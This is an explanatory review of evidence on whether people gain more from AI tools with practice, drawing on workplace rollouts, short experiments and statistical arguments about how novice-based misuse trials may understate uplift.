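# Do Gains from AI Tools Grow with Practice? Workplace Evidence and Misuse Trials with Novice Users

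## What grows with practice, and why misuse trials depend on it

AI developers, governments and independent researchers run experiments with human participants to find out whether a language model would help people do something dangerous, such as growing a virus or breaking into a computer network. In a common design, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, one group can use AI tools and a control group has only ordinary internet access. *Uplift* is how much better people do with AI access than comparable people without it, measured as a difference or a ratio. A *misuse trial* is an experiment that measures uplift on harmful tasks or on safe stand-ins for them.

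If such a trial gives newcomers a few hours with a model and finds little uplift, the developer must then decide whether the model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability or uplift at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if they had passed one and the company had put stricter safeguards in place and checked that these were sufficient. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that text in February, and Anthropic clarified its definition of the threshold for AI research and development in April, so the notion is still in use. A finding of little uplift suggests that a model is well short of a threshold, but it is weaker evidence than it appears if the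 same participants would have done much better after six months of daily use.

How much weaker depends on the *learning curve*, the relation between how long a person has used AI tools and how much they benefit from them. Some of the people who run these trials expect it to be steep. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had experience measuring uplift in fields from biosecurity to education. The only interviewee from an AI company thought that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another interviewee complained that studies conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would perform some years after a model's launch, once they have become much better at using it. People in safety work often want to know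 about these later users, but a trial with newcomers measures current performance. Both interviewees were stating expectations, and neither offered a measurement of how fast people improve.

The skill that grows with practice is largely *elicitation*, which means using prompting, tools or persistence to get a model to show the ability it has. A model that can diagnose a failed laboratory procedure may still give generic advice in response to a vague question. A practised user might upload a photograph, list what has already gone wrong, or ask a second model the same question.

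Researchers use the word "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares three uses. The research organisation RAND defines it broadly as any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute focuses more narrowly on what bad actors could do, and OpenAI sometimes uses it for differences between model versions. Paskov and colleagues call the word a misnomer because it presupposes an improvement, while the measured effect can be zero or negative. They cite a 2025 trial in which software developers worked more slowly with AI tools.

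### Experience with the tool and experience in the domain

A "novice" can be someone who lacks either *domain experience*, meaning skill and time in the job or subject itself, or *tool experience*, meaning hours or months spent using AI models or a particular AI product. A senior programmer on her first day with an AI code editor has a great deal of domain experience and no tool experience. She can tell at a glance that a suggested function will fail under load, but may not know how much of the surrounding code to give the editor. A trainee programmer who has used chatbots daily for two years has plenty of tool experience but little domain experience. He knows how to get a long and confident answer out of a model, but may be unable to judge whether it is right.

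Experience in a domain and experience with a tool get mixed up because the slogans about them sound contradictory. "Novices gain most" usually refers to experience in the domain. It means that people new to a job have more to gain from a tool that supplies what their experienced colleagues already know. "Practice pays" refers to experience with the tool. Both slogans could be true of the same workplace, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

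In misuse trials, a "novice" is normally someone new to biology, chemistry or computer security, who may still have a lot of experience with chatbots. An undergraduate who has never held a pipette may have been writing essays with a chatbot for years. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that evaluators describe their sample, and gives age, education and previous experience in chemistry and biology as examples. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring "AI literacy" and domain expertise separately before assigning participants to groups, because these are expected to have the strongest influence on how much AI helps. That expectation is a prediction, and the data on whether tool experience belongs alongside domain experience are limited.

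### Doing well with AI and gaining from it

Uplift is the difference between a person's performance with AI and without it, so it can grow even when performance with AI stays the same. Suppose a translator scores 60 on a test unaided and 75 with a model. A year later she still scores 75 with the model, but her own skill has declined and she scores 50 without it. Her uplift has risen from 15 points to 25, although she has learned nothing about using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this kind of skill atrophy among the harms that trials should monitor. Such atrophy mostly complicates workplace evidence, since a newcomer to virology has little unaided skill to lose.

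Telling such cases apart requires more than a single figure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for humans alone, the AI alone and humans working with the AI, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The AI-alone score is especially useful for studying practice. If a model working alone solves 80% of a set of problems and newcomers working with it solve 50%, the newcomers are not using much of its ability, and better elicitation might recover some of it. If the two scores are close, practice has less room to help, at least on those problems.

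Which group gains more from AI can also depend on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios. Imagine that newcomers to AI succeed at a task 10% of the time unaided and 20% of the time with a model, while long-time users, who in this example also know more biology, go from 30% to 45%. The long-time users gain more in percentage points (15 against 10) but less as a ratio (1.5 times against 2 times). This problem is well known in epidemiology, and *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* warns that whether an effect differs between subgroups depends on the scale. Misuse trials often report ratios, as the survey of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows, so a claim that practised users get "more uplift" should include the underlying success rates.

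### Other reasons why longer-term users may appear to gain more

Most data on experience with AI tools come from people who chose to start using them and to continue. When users with longer *tenure* (the time since they signed up for a product) seem to benefit more, learning is one explanation, but there are at least four others.

Anyone who has used a chatbot for two years has used several generations of it, so some of what looks like growing skill is the product getting better. A model can also change while its name stays the same. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed the same model refusing many more requests than before, after an update that had removed access to the earlier snapshot. A change like that would make users look as if they were getting worse.

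The average gain from a tool can rise over time because dissatisfied users who gained little stop using it and drop out of the data, a bias called *survivorship*. If 100 people start using a tool, and half gain 20 points while half gain nothing, the average gain is 10 points. If 40 of those who gained nothing have quit after six months, the average among the remaining 60 is nearly 17, even though nobody has improved.

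Users also changed which tasks they gave the model. As people learn which tasks a model does well, they stop giving it the others, so their average benefit per task rises even if they handle each task as before. This learning is valuable at work, but it carries over poorly to a misuse trial, where the researchers set the task. A real attacker, however, can choose among several ways to reach the same goal, and may choose better if they know what models are good at.

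Finally, early adopters differed from the start. They may have been more technically able or more curious, or had work that suited the tools, and might have outperformed late adopters on their first day of use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes the selection bias from voluntary adoption as severe. The direction of this bias is unclear, because if early adopters are also stronger workers, and weaker workers gain most, early adopters could show a smaller gain despite using the tools better.

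No simple comparison removes all four. Comparing longtime and new users in the same week, on the same model, removes the effect of model improvement but not the differences between people who joined early and stayed and people who have just arrived. Following the same individuals over time removes those differences, and survivorship too if the researchers keep tracking those who quit, but it mixes the users' own progress with the effects of new model releases. Both comparisons also need to hold the tasks constant.

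### What a trial can detect

A *randomized trial* uses chance to decide who gets the model, so the groups with and without it will on average be alike in talent, motivation and everything else. The difference in their results therefore estimates the effect of access. The estimate comes with a *confidence interval*, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. An interval that runs from a small loss to a large gain is compatible with both no effect and a large gain.

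A *moderator* is a characteristic of participants that changes the size of an effect. To test whether tool experience is a moderator, researchers compare the uplift among practised participants with the uplift among newcomers. In most trials, though, researchers randomly assign only access to the model, not experience. People who use chatbots a lot also differ from newcomers in other ways, so even a clear difference between the subgroups would not prove that practice caused it.

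A clear difference is also hard to get. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, sets out the arithmetic. Let N people take part, half of them with the model, and let σ be the standard deviation of individual results, a measure of how much people vary. Each group has N/2 members, so the standard error of the overall effect (the typical size of its chance error) is

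√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

Now split the participants into equal halves, practised and unpractised. The difference between the two uplifts involves four averages, each over only N/4 people, and its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, detecting a difference between subgroups as large as the overall effect takes four times as many participants.

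Studies of this kind are usually too small to estimate these effects precisely. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. For a pass-or-fail task with a success rate near one half, σ is about 0.5, and the formulas give a 95% interval of about 19 percentage points either side of the estimate for the overall uplift, and about 37 points either side for the difference in uplift between practised and unpractised participants. If the true uplift were 10 points for newcomers and 40 for practised users, a trial of that size could easily miss the difference.

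Gelman regards a subgroup difference half as large as the overall effect as a sensible default, and detecting one takes 16 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect would have a 10% chance of detecting such a difference, and statistically significant estimates of the difference would exaggerate it more than threefold on average. Larger differences are easier to detect. If newcomers gained nothing and practised users gained 40 points, the difference would be twice the overall effect of 20, and a trial large enough to find the overall effect would also find the difference. Ordinary sample sizes are therefore enough to test the claim that people without tool experience get no uplift, provided that the subgroups are balanced, but they may well not be. If only a tenth of the participants are practised, the standard error of the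 difference is 3.3 times that of the overall effect, and detecting a difference as large as that effect takes about 11 times the sample.

A trial that reports no significant moderation by AI experience has therefore usually shown very little. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* notes that a non-significant result from a low-powered test is not strong evidence against a moderator, and *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such tests can create a false sense of consistency. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public wet-lab misuse trial to date, found no significant moderation by prior experience with language models, but noted that its results might underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve.

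*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, even with larger samples, because the context varies too much. It recommends that researchers aim instead for a rich description of how people work with the model. Such close observation could well reveal what practised users do differently, but it cannot measure how much this improves their results, and a developer applying a threshold needs at least a rough figure.

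A trial could estimate that figure with fewer participants by randomizing the practice itself. Everyone would use the model in the test, but a random half would first spend some weeks using it on unrelated work. If that practice doesn't change unaided performance, which seems likely for work outside the subject of the test, any difference between the two halves' results with the model is also a difference in uplift. The comparison involves two groups instead of four, so its standard error is again 2σ/√N.

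## Short experiments with people new to the tools

Few trials randomize weeks of practice, but several experiments show how much people gain from an AI model in their first hour or two of using it. One of them also randomized half an hour of instruction. The best-known experiments date from 2022 and 2023, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. But hardly anyone had long experience with such tools then, so they are a good record of how beginners perform.

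### Gains in the first hour

In early 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a short report. Each task took 20 to 30 minutes. Everyone did the first unaided, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% sooner, and graders rated their texts about 18% higher. Noy and Zhang released their first results about three months after ChatGPT came out, so no participant can have had more than three months of practice with it, and many had none. Weaker writers gained most, as Dang and Nguyen (2026) note in *Verified, not generated*, but this finding is about writing skill, not skill with ChatGPT.

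The time saved was even larger in a trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. In 2022 Sida Peng and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sell Copilot, hired 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the saving was wide, from 21% to 89%. Copilot was not yet generally available, so few of the programmers could have used it for long.

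Neither result fits the expectation of one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees that a complete novice with generative AI would show little uplift. But the tasks were easy to delegate to a chatbot. It will write a usable press release from a one-sentence request that repeats the assignment, and public code contains many web servers for a model to have learned from. The participants were also professionals who could tell a good press release from a bad one or see that a server worked, while someone new to virology can't judge a chatbot's virology work in the same way.

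In a 2024 experiment, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, gave generalist consultants three data-science tasks that a model could not complete alone, with 90 minutes for each, and let half the consultants use generative AI. *Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities* reports that, on a task that required code to clean a data set, consultants with AI scored 86% of the benchmark set by BCG's data scientists, 49 points more than consultants without AI. So people can gain a great deal from a model in a field they don't know, at least where they can run the result and see whether it works. But some of these consultants may have already used chatbots for a year or more, so the result does not show what people new to both the field and the tool would achieve.

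### Half an hour of instruction

BCG had run a larger experiment in 2023 with researchers from Harvard Business School and other universities. Its participants were 758 junior consultants. About half worked on a product task, in which they proposed a new shoe for a neglected market, planned its launch and wrote the marketing copy. The designers chose this task because GPT-4, then the most capable model available, did it well. The other half worked on a brand task, in which they used financial data and interview notes to decide where a fictional company should invest. This task had a right answer, and the designers made it complex enough that GPT-4's first attempt would be wrong.

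Each consultant first did a similar task without AI and was then randomly assigned to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 after an overview of how to use it. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023), in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, describe the overview as a crash course of about 30 minutes. Participants heard about good practice, saw an example, and tried GPT-4 on the task they had just completed. Those about to do the brand task also saw GPT-4 fail at reasoning and were warned not to rely on it heavily.

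| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product task: quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product task: share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product task: average minutes spent | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand task: share with the right answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: average minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: graders' rating for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

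On the product task, GPT-4 without any instruction raised quality by 30%, and GPT-4 with the overview raised it by 34%. The overview's added benefit was small, about 0.18 points on the ten-point scale (95% interval roughly 0.04 to 0.31). The overview had no clear effect on how many questions participants completed.

GPT-4's own draft was already about as good as most participants could make it. Candelon and colleagues found that submissions tended to rank about 17 percentile places lower for every 10% they differed from that draft. This is only a correlation, and people who edited heavily may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that practice can add little on work of this kind.

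On the brand task, by contrast, consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse than those without it, and those who had heard the warning did worst of all. Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident about their ability to use the model. The other results fit that idea, since the trained group spent the least time on the task and wrote the most coherent answers but was wrong most often. This explanation is still a conjecture, and the extra harm from training is itself uncertain. Based on the group averages, the trained GPT-4 group scored 11 points lower than the untrained one, with a 95% interval from about 23 points worse to 1 point better. Chance could just about explain the gap, but the interval rules out a substantial benefit from the training.

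The crash course lasted only half an hour, so this was not a test of long experience. The course covered the task that participants were about to do and gave them a second try at a similar one, so part of the small gain on the product task may come from rehearsal. Someone who has used a model daily for months has seen it get questions wrong when they knew the answer, and may be warier of it than someone who has seen one staged failure. Even the four hours of training in the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues are little compared with months of daily use.

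The researchers asked participants how often they had used ChatGPT before. Adjusting for their answers hardly changed the estimated effects on the product task, as expected with random assignment, but this does not show whether practised users gained more than the others. Gains on that task varied more clearly with unaided skill. The consultants with the weakest unaided results improved by 43% and those with the strongest by 17%.

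### When users fail to get what the model knows

On the brand task, the consultants accepted an answer they should have rejected. A trial of medical advice found instead that users did not end up with the right answer even though the model could give it. Andrew Bean and colleagues, who first released their results in 2025, gave 1,298 members of the British public written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

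When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time. A developer who looked only at the models' own scores would have expected a large uplift for users, but there was none.

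Users often didn't tell the model about symptoms that were in the description in front of them, and when the model named the right condition, they often failed to include it in their answer. Practice with chatbots might well fix the first problem, because a practised user would probably type in the whole description and ask what other information would help. The second problem has more to do with medical knowledge, because the user has to pick the right suggestion out of several plausible ones. So although better use of the model could recover up to 60 points, it is unclear how much of that would come from experience with the tool.

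Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tried to directly measure skill with the tool. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. They randomly assigned each student to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or any other resources, such as textbooks, videos and classmates, but no language model. On the exam at the end, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

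The students gained more from ChatGPT if they had more of what Anand and Idan call "AI Interaction Competence", the ability to write precise prompts, check what comes back and refine the exchange. Neither their grades nor their prior knowledge of the subject clearly predicted who gained. Students who knew little about the subject made large gains only if they had this competence. If that is right, a misuse trial full of people who lack it would miss much of what subject novices who have it could do.

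The evidence for it is weak, however. Anand and Idan contradict themselves about how they measured this competence. In describing the opening survey, they list it among the things that students rated for themselves, but in their results section they say that they inferred it from behaviour and that students did not assess it. If students did rate themselves, the measure may partly capture confidence or enthusiasm. The exam also tested knowledge of how language models work, and people who use the models well probably know more about this. That makes it hard to separate tool experience from domain experience, even after adjusting for scores on an entry test. Dropout was also uneven, with twenty students leaving the group without ChatGPT before the exam and nine leaving the group with it.

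Even a sound measure of competence would not measure practice with the tools. Some of the skilled students may have learned from hundreds of hours with chatbots, while others may be careful readers who ask good questions of anyone, a skill that does not grow with tool experience.

A study of small businesses in Kenya suggests that skill with AI may depend more on choosing which advice to act on than on asking good questions. Dang and Nguyen report that Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs an AI adviser and found no effect on average, because stronger performers did better with it and weaker ones did worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Dang and Nguyen call the expertise needed for that choice the *judgement burden*.

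Dang and Nguyen studied first-year economics students at a British university who received AI-generated study guides, quizzes and podcasts that a teaching assistant had already checked. The students never had to prompt the model themselves. The share of examination marks below an important grade boundary fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to what the comparison groups would predict, and about three-quarters of the average gain came from the lowest fifth of marks. Access was not randomized, and the study compared only two year groups of 85 students each, so other differences between the years could have contributed. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if weaker students lose out mainly because they cannot tell good output from bad. Participants in a misuse trial have to judge the output themselves, and months of writing emails with a chatbot may not teach them to do that for biology.

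### How quickly people improve

Anand and Idan also randomized study time. Among the ChatGPT users who had scored low on the entry test, one subgroup had to study for four hours a day instead of three. The extra time with ChatGPT, three hours in total, made no visible difference. That subgroup averaged 37%, compared with 38% for the subgroup on the normal schedule.

These subgroups must have been small. If half of the 179 students had used ChatGPT, and all of those had scored low and split evenly into the design's four subgroups, each subgroup would have had about 22 members. The 95% interval for the difference would then extend about 13 points either side, which is wider than the whole effect of ChatGPT in the trial. The result is therefore evidence against a very steep early learning curve, but little evidence against a gentler one.

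Another subgroup received a list of topics to study, in a sensible order, and averaged 45%. The list seemed to help most where AI Interaction Competence was low, although neither result reached the usual standard of statistical significance. A plan may therefore replace some of the skill of using the model. If so, experience with the tools will matter less in a trial that breaks a dangerous task into steps for participants than in a real attempt, where people must work out the steps themselves. Anand and Idan recommend that firms give staff 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting and checking, but none of their own groups received any, so their trial did not measure its effect.

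People adapted within minutes in an image-generator experiment that Eaman Jahani and colleagues reported in 2024. About 1,900 participants each wrote at least ten prompts to try to reproduce a target picture. They were randomly assigned either DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, and did not know which they had. Those with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target and wrote longer, more descriptive prompts.

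To measure how much the prompts had contributed to the improvement, the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. This produced about half of the improvement. The other half appeared only with prompts that people had written while using DALL-E 3. In another group, software rewrote participants' prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, and more than half of the newer model's advantage disappeared, apparently because the rewriting did not serve the users' aim.

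So people pick up some elicitation skill quickly and without teaching, and a misuse trial that lasts a day or more will already include it. But the image task was unusually easy to learn from, because after every attempt participants could compare their picture with the target and see what was missing. Feedback on growing cells is much slower, so ten attempts could take months. A beginner who asks a model how to do it may learn only days later that the cells have died, and even then may not know whether the advice or their own carelessness was to blame.

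### The pooled programming studies

The measured benefits of AI in programming have apparently not risen year by year, as one might expect if practice mattered a great deal. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 16 estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity from 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025. The pooled difference between programmers with and without AI, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g), was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. When they added the studies in order of publication, the running estimate settled at 0.331, although the models had improved greatly over those years. Maier and colleagues suggest that neither raw model capability nor AI literacy may be the main driver of the gains.

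That inference uses the year of publication as a stand-in for tool experience. Programmers in general had more practice with AI by 2025, but the participants in any given study may have been using its particular tool for the first time. Maier and colleagues tested six characteristics that might explain why the studies differ, including the programming language and the type of assistant, but not tool experience. The closest characteristic divided participants into students, experienced programmers and mixed groups, which reflects domain experience rather than experience with the tool.

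Of the six factors, only the setting had a clear influence. Laboratory experiments gave a g of 0.73, studies in companies 0.19 and studies of open-source projects 0.01, and the last two were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The laboratory result and the Copilot trial are both evidence that people can gain a lot on short, well-defined tasks without much practice. The laboratory figure may be too high, since studies with a lower risk of bias tended to find smaller effects (0.08 against 0.50), though that difference could be due to chance.

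The trend over time is also hard to interpret because Maier and colleagues did not separate the settings when they added up the studies year by year. If later studies took place more often in companies and open-source projects, where effects were smaller, that shift could have cancelled out a rise within each setting.

A running average changes slowly. Suppose that the first 12 estimates averaged 0.33 and the last four averaged 0.53 because their users were more practised. With equal weights, the pooled value would rise only to 0.38, which would be indistinguishable from noise given an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The studies also disagree so much that the true effect in a new one could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 1.3. Averages like these could stay flat for years while individual programmers got considerably better at using the tools. To find out whether programmers are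 improving, researchers would need to follow the same people or record their hours of use.

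## Company rollouts followed over months

A *rollout*, the introduction of a tool across a company, can show whether the gain from an AI tool grows over months of use, which an experiment lasting an afternoon cannot. If practice matters a great deal, people should gain little in their first month with the tool and more later. The gain should appear at once and then stay level if beginners already get most of the benefit.

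A fair comparison is hard to find because companies seldom choose at random who gets a tool, and they often give it to everyone before long, which leaves no comparison group just as the first users become experienced. Researchers therefore use *staggered* rollouts, in which people get the tool in different months. Suppose a support agent resolves 2.0 chats an hour before getting an assistant and 2.4 afterwards, while colleagues still waiting for it go from 2.0 to 2.1. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gains, 0.3 chats an hour. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, works only if, without the assistant, the agent would have improved as much as the colleagues did, which nobody can observe. Repeating the calculation for each month after people get the tool shows how the gain changes over time.

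### A support assistant that needed no prompts

In autumn 2020, a large company that sells business software began giving its customer-support agents an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, of whom 1,636 used the assistant during the study period. The agents answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat, and chats averaged about 40 minutes. During a chat, the assistant displayed suggested replies and links to internal documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

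Access to the assistant was not random. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online session, which only two trainers were available to run, and the company had bought a limited number of places. Managers chose who went and when, and tried to send members of the same team to different sessions so that service would not suffer. About 5% of the average team had access in October 2020, and about 70% did by January 2021. Much of the timing depended on when trainers were available, which makes comparing agents with and without the assistant more reliable. But the agents who got it were already more productive, resolving 2.0 chats an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it.

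Comparing each agent with their own earlier results removes fixed differences of this kind. The company had also run a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents, and the effects were similar. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not know which agents were in the pilot's control group, so they had to compare the treated agents with everyone else who lacked access. The pilot therefore offers little of a randomized trial's usual protection against bias.

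With the assistant, agents resolved 0.30 more chats an hour, a 15% gain over their earlier average of 1.97. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 14% in the first version of the study in 2023, before the 2025 journal version.) Agents finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed, so on average their work did not get worse as they sped up. This makes resolved chats per hour a fairer measure of productivity than a simple count of output.

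The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing measurable. Agents in their first month at the company resolved about 0.7 more chats an hour with the assistant, while those with more than a year there showed no gain. The most skilled agents resolved slightly fewer of their customers' problems than before. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that an assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba also disrupted the work of the top customer-service agents, and that it improved conversations with customers without resolving more of their problems.

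These differences concern domain experience, since agents with years in the job and agents in their first week were equally new to the assistant.

Agents' gains from the assistant were already large in their first month of using it, grew slightly in the second, and then stayed level until the end of the data. Agents who joined later got a more recently updated version, but their first-month gains were about the same, so improvements to the software probably did not hide a decline in what people got out of it.

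One reason to interpret this flat trend cautiously is that the assistant offered suggestions without being asked. Agents did not have to work out what to ask, how much background to give or when to try again, which are the skills that someone using a chatbot for an unfamiliar task would be expected to learn. The main skill left to learn was telling good suggestions from bad ones, which probably depends more on knowledge of the job than on practice with the assistant.

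The data are also monthly. A full-time agent spends about 150 hours a month in chats, far more time than participants get with a model in most experiments. If the gain had climbed steadily from zero to its full level over the first week and then stopped growing, the first month's average would still have been seven-eighths of the full level. The graph would have shown a large gain in the first month and a slightly larger one in the second, which is close to what it did show. The study is therefore good evidence against slow improvement over many months with this kind of tool, but it can't rule out steep improvement over the first few dozen hours.

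The results for new hires seem at first to contradict the flat path. New hires with and without the assistant all started at about 1.8 resolved chats an hour. Those who had it from their first day reached 2.5 within two months and more than 3 within five, while those who never got it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. The gap between the groups therefore widened over the first months, as we would expect if gains grew with practice. But people who start a job and a tool on the same day gain experience with both at once, so the two effects are hard to separate. The curves are also simple group averages, without the adjustments used in the main estimate, and turnover in such jobs is high, so the people still there after five months may not resemble those who started.

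### Learning the job from the tool

Agents changed how they used the assistant over time. They followed 38% of its suggestions on average, and those who followed the most in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. The most reluctant agents, who at first followed fewer than one suggestion in five, increased that share by more than half within five months. Agents with over a year in the job started at 30% and newer ones at 37%, but the two groups had converged by the fifth month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed individual agents, so the change was not simply due to reluctant users leaving.

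If following suggestions caused the gains, this growing trust should have raised the average gain, but the average did not rise after the second month. Perhaps the assistant best suited the work of agents who followed many suggestions early on, and other agents had less to gain from following as many. The most skilled agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as anyone else, but they gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly, so increased use is a poor sign that agents are using the assistant more effectively.

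Outages lasting from a few minutes to a few hours made it possible to test what agents had learned from the assistant. During these outages, agents who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Their chats were around 15% to 25% shorter, compared with 10% to 15% when the assistant was working, and the reduction was larger for agents who had used it for longer. Only agents who had followed many suggestions from the beginning showed this improvement. They seem to have learned better ways of diagnosing problems or talking to customers.

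Because the assistant was switched off, the improvement must have come from agents getting better at customer support, not at using the assistant. The estimates are too noisy to establish whether the assistant still saved experienced users time, though taken literally they imply that these users were at least as fast without it. Outages were rare, the chats during them may have been easier, and the data cover only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Still, a gain over pre-adoption performance can stay level while less of it comes from the tool's immediate help and more from skill the person has kept.

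Evidence from other professions on whether people learn a job by working with AI is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment in which David Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI tool. The lawyers wrote better drafts with the tool, but in a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers outperformed the control group. The junior lawyers' average was no better than the control group's, and more of their scores were either poor or good. The paper also cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After they began using AI assistance, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

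In a misuse trial that lasts several weeks, participants could likewise learn some biology from the model while also getting better at using it. Comparing them with a control group that never had the model would measure the combined effect. That comparison is right for judging risk, since an attacker benefits from both, but not for finding out whether people get better at using models.

### How slow take-up can look like practice

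Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large, anonymous electronics manufacturer did randomize access. Their developers were offered GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from the web-server trial, in its 2022 and 2023 versions. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*.

At Microsoft, about half of 1,746 developers got access in September 2022, and the rest got it the following April. Accenture gave access to 61% of 320 developers in July 2023, along with training and encouragement from managers, and opened it to the others in December. The manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers within about six weeks but randomized the order of the invitations.

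Cui and colleagues mainly counted *pull requests*, proposals to add code to a shared project, which other developers usually review first. Pooling the three companies, they estimated that using Copilot raised pull requests by 26%, with a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 46%. The estimates for each company were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was distinguishable from zero. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off many of the participants, and including that experiment's poor-quality data would lower the pooled estimate to 21%.

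These percentages refer to developers who adopted the tool. In the first two weeks, 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up. After two reminder emails in February 2023, the figure rose to 42.5% within two weeks. At all three companies, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot during the study, although it was free to them and worked inside their usual software.

Slow take-up of this kind can look exactly like a learning curve. If Copilot made every user 25% more productive from the first day and nobody ever got better at using it, the average output of all developers with access would be 2.1% higher than the control group's when 8.5% of them were using it. It would be 10.6% higher when 42.5% were using it. A manager who looked only at those averages would see the benefit grow fivefold and might well attribute the growth to practice.

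The standard correction divides the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in take-up, which in this example gives 25% both times. For the 29 weeks before Microsoft's control group got access, Cui and colleagues estimated that the offer of Copilot raised pull requests by 3.9% and that using it raised them by 22%. The ratio of these estimates implies that less than a fifth of those with access had signed up in an average week. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, because so few people used the tool for most of that time.

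Even this correction does not account for how often developers used Copilot. Cui and colleagues counted a developer as a user from the first day of use onwards, whether or not they continued. Someone who tried Copilot once in October and started using it every day in March would appear to gain more with experience, when the real change was in how often they used it. However, the average also includes people who were disappointed and gave up, so survivorship bias cannot inflate it.

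To look for learning, Cui and colleagues compared the effect in a developer's first three months of use with the effect after that:

| Effect on pull requests | First three months | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing those who chose to adopt with those who had not | 2.2% (−3% to 7%) | 10.6% (4% to 17%) |
| Using only the random assignment | 32% (−4% to 68%) | 32% (−12% to 75%) |

The intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors. The first row looks like learning, but its long-term users had all adopted Copilot fairly early, and they had newer versions of it in the later months. The second row avoids the bias from people choosing when to start, and it shows no change. But its intervals are so wide that the effect could have doubled or halved undetected. These were the largest set of randomized workplace trials of a coding assistant at the time, with close to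 5,000 participants, but they could not show whether gains grow with practice, partly because control groups got access after a few months.

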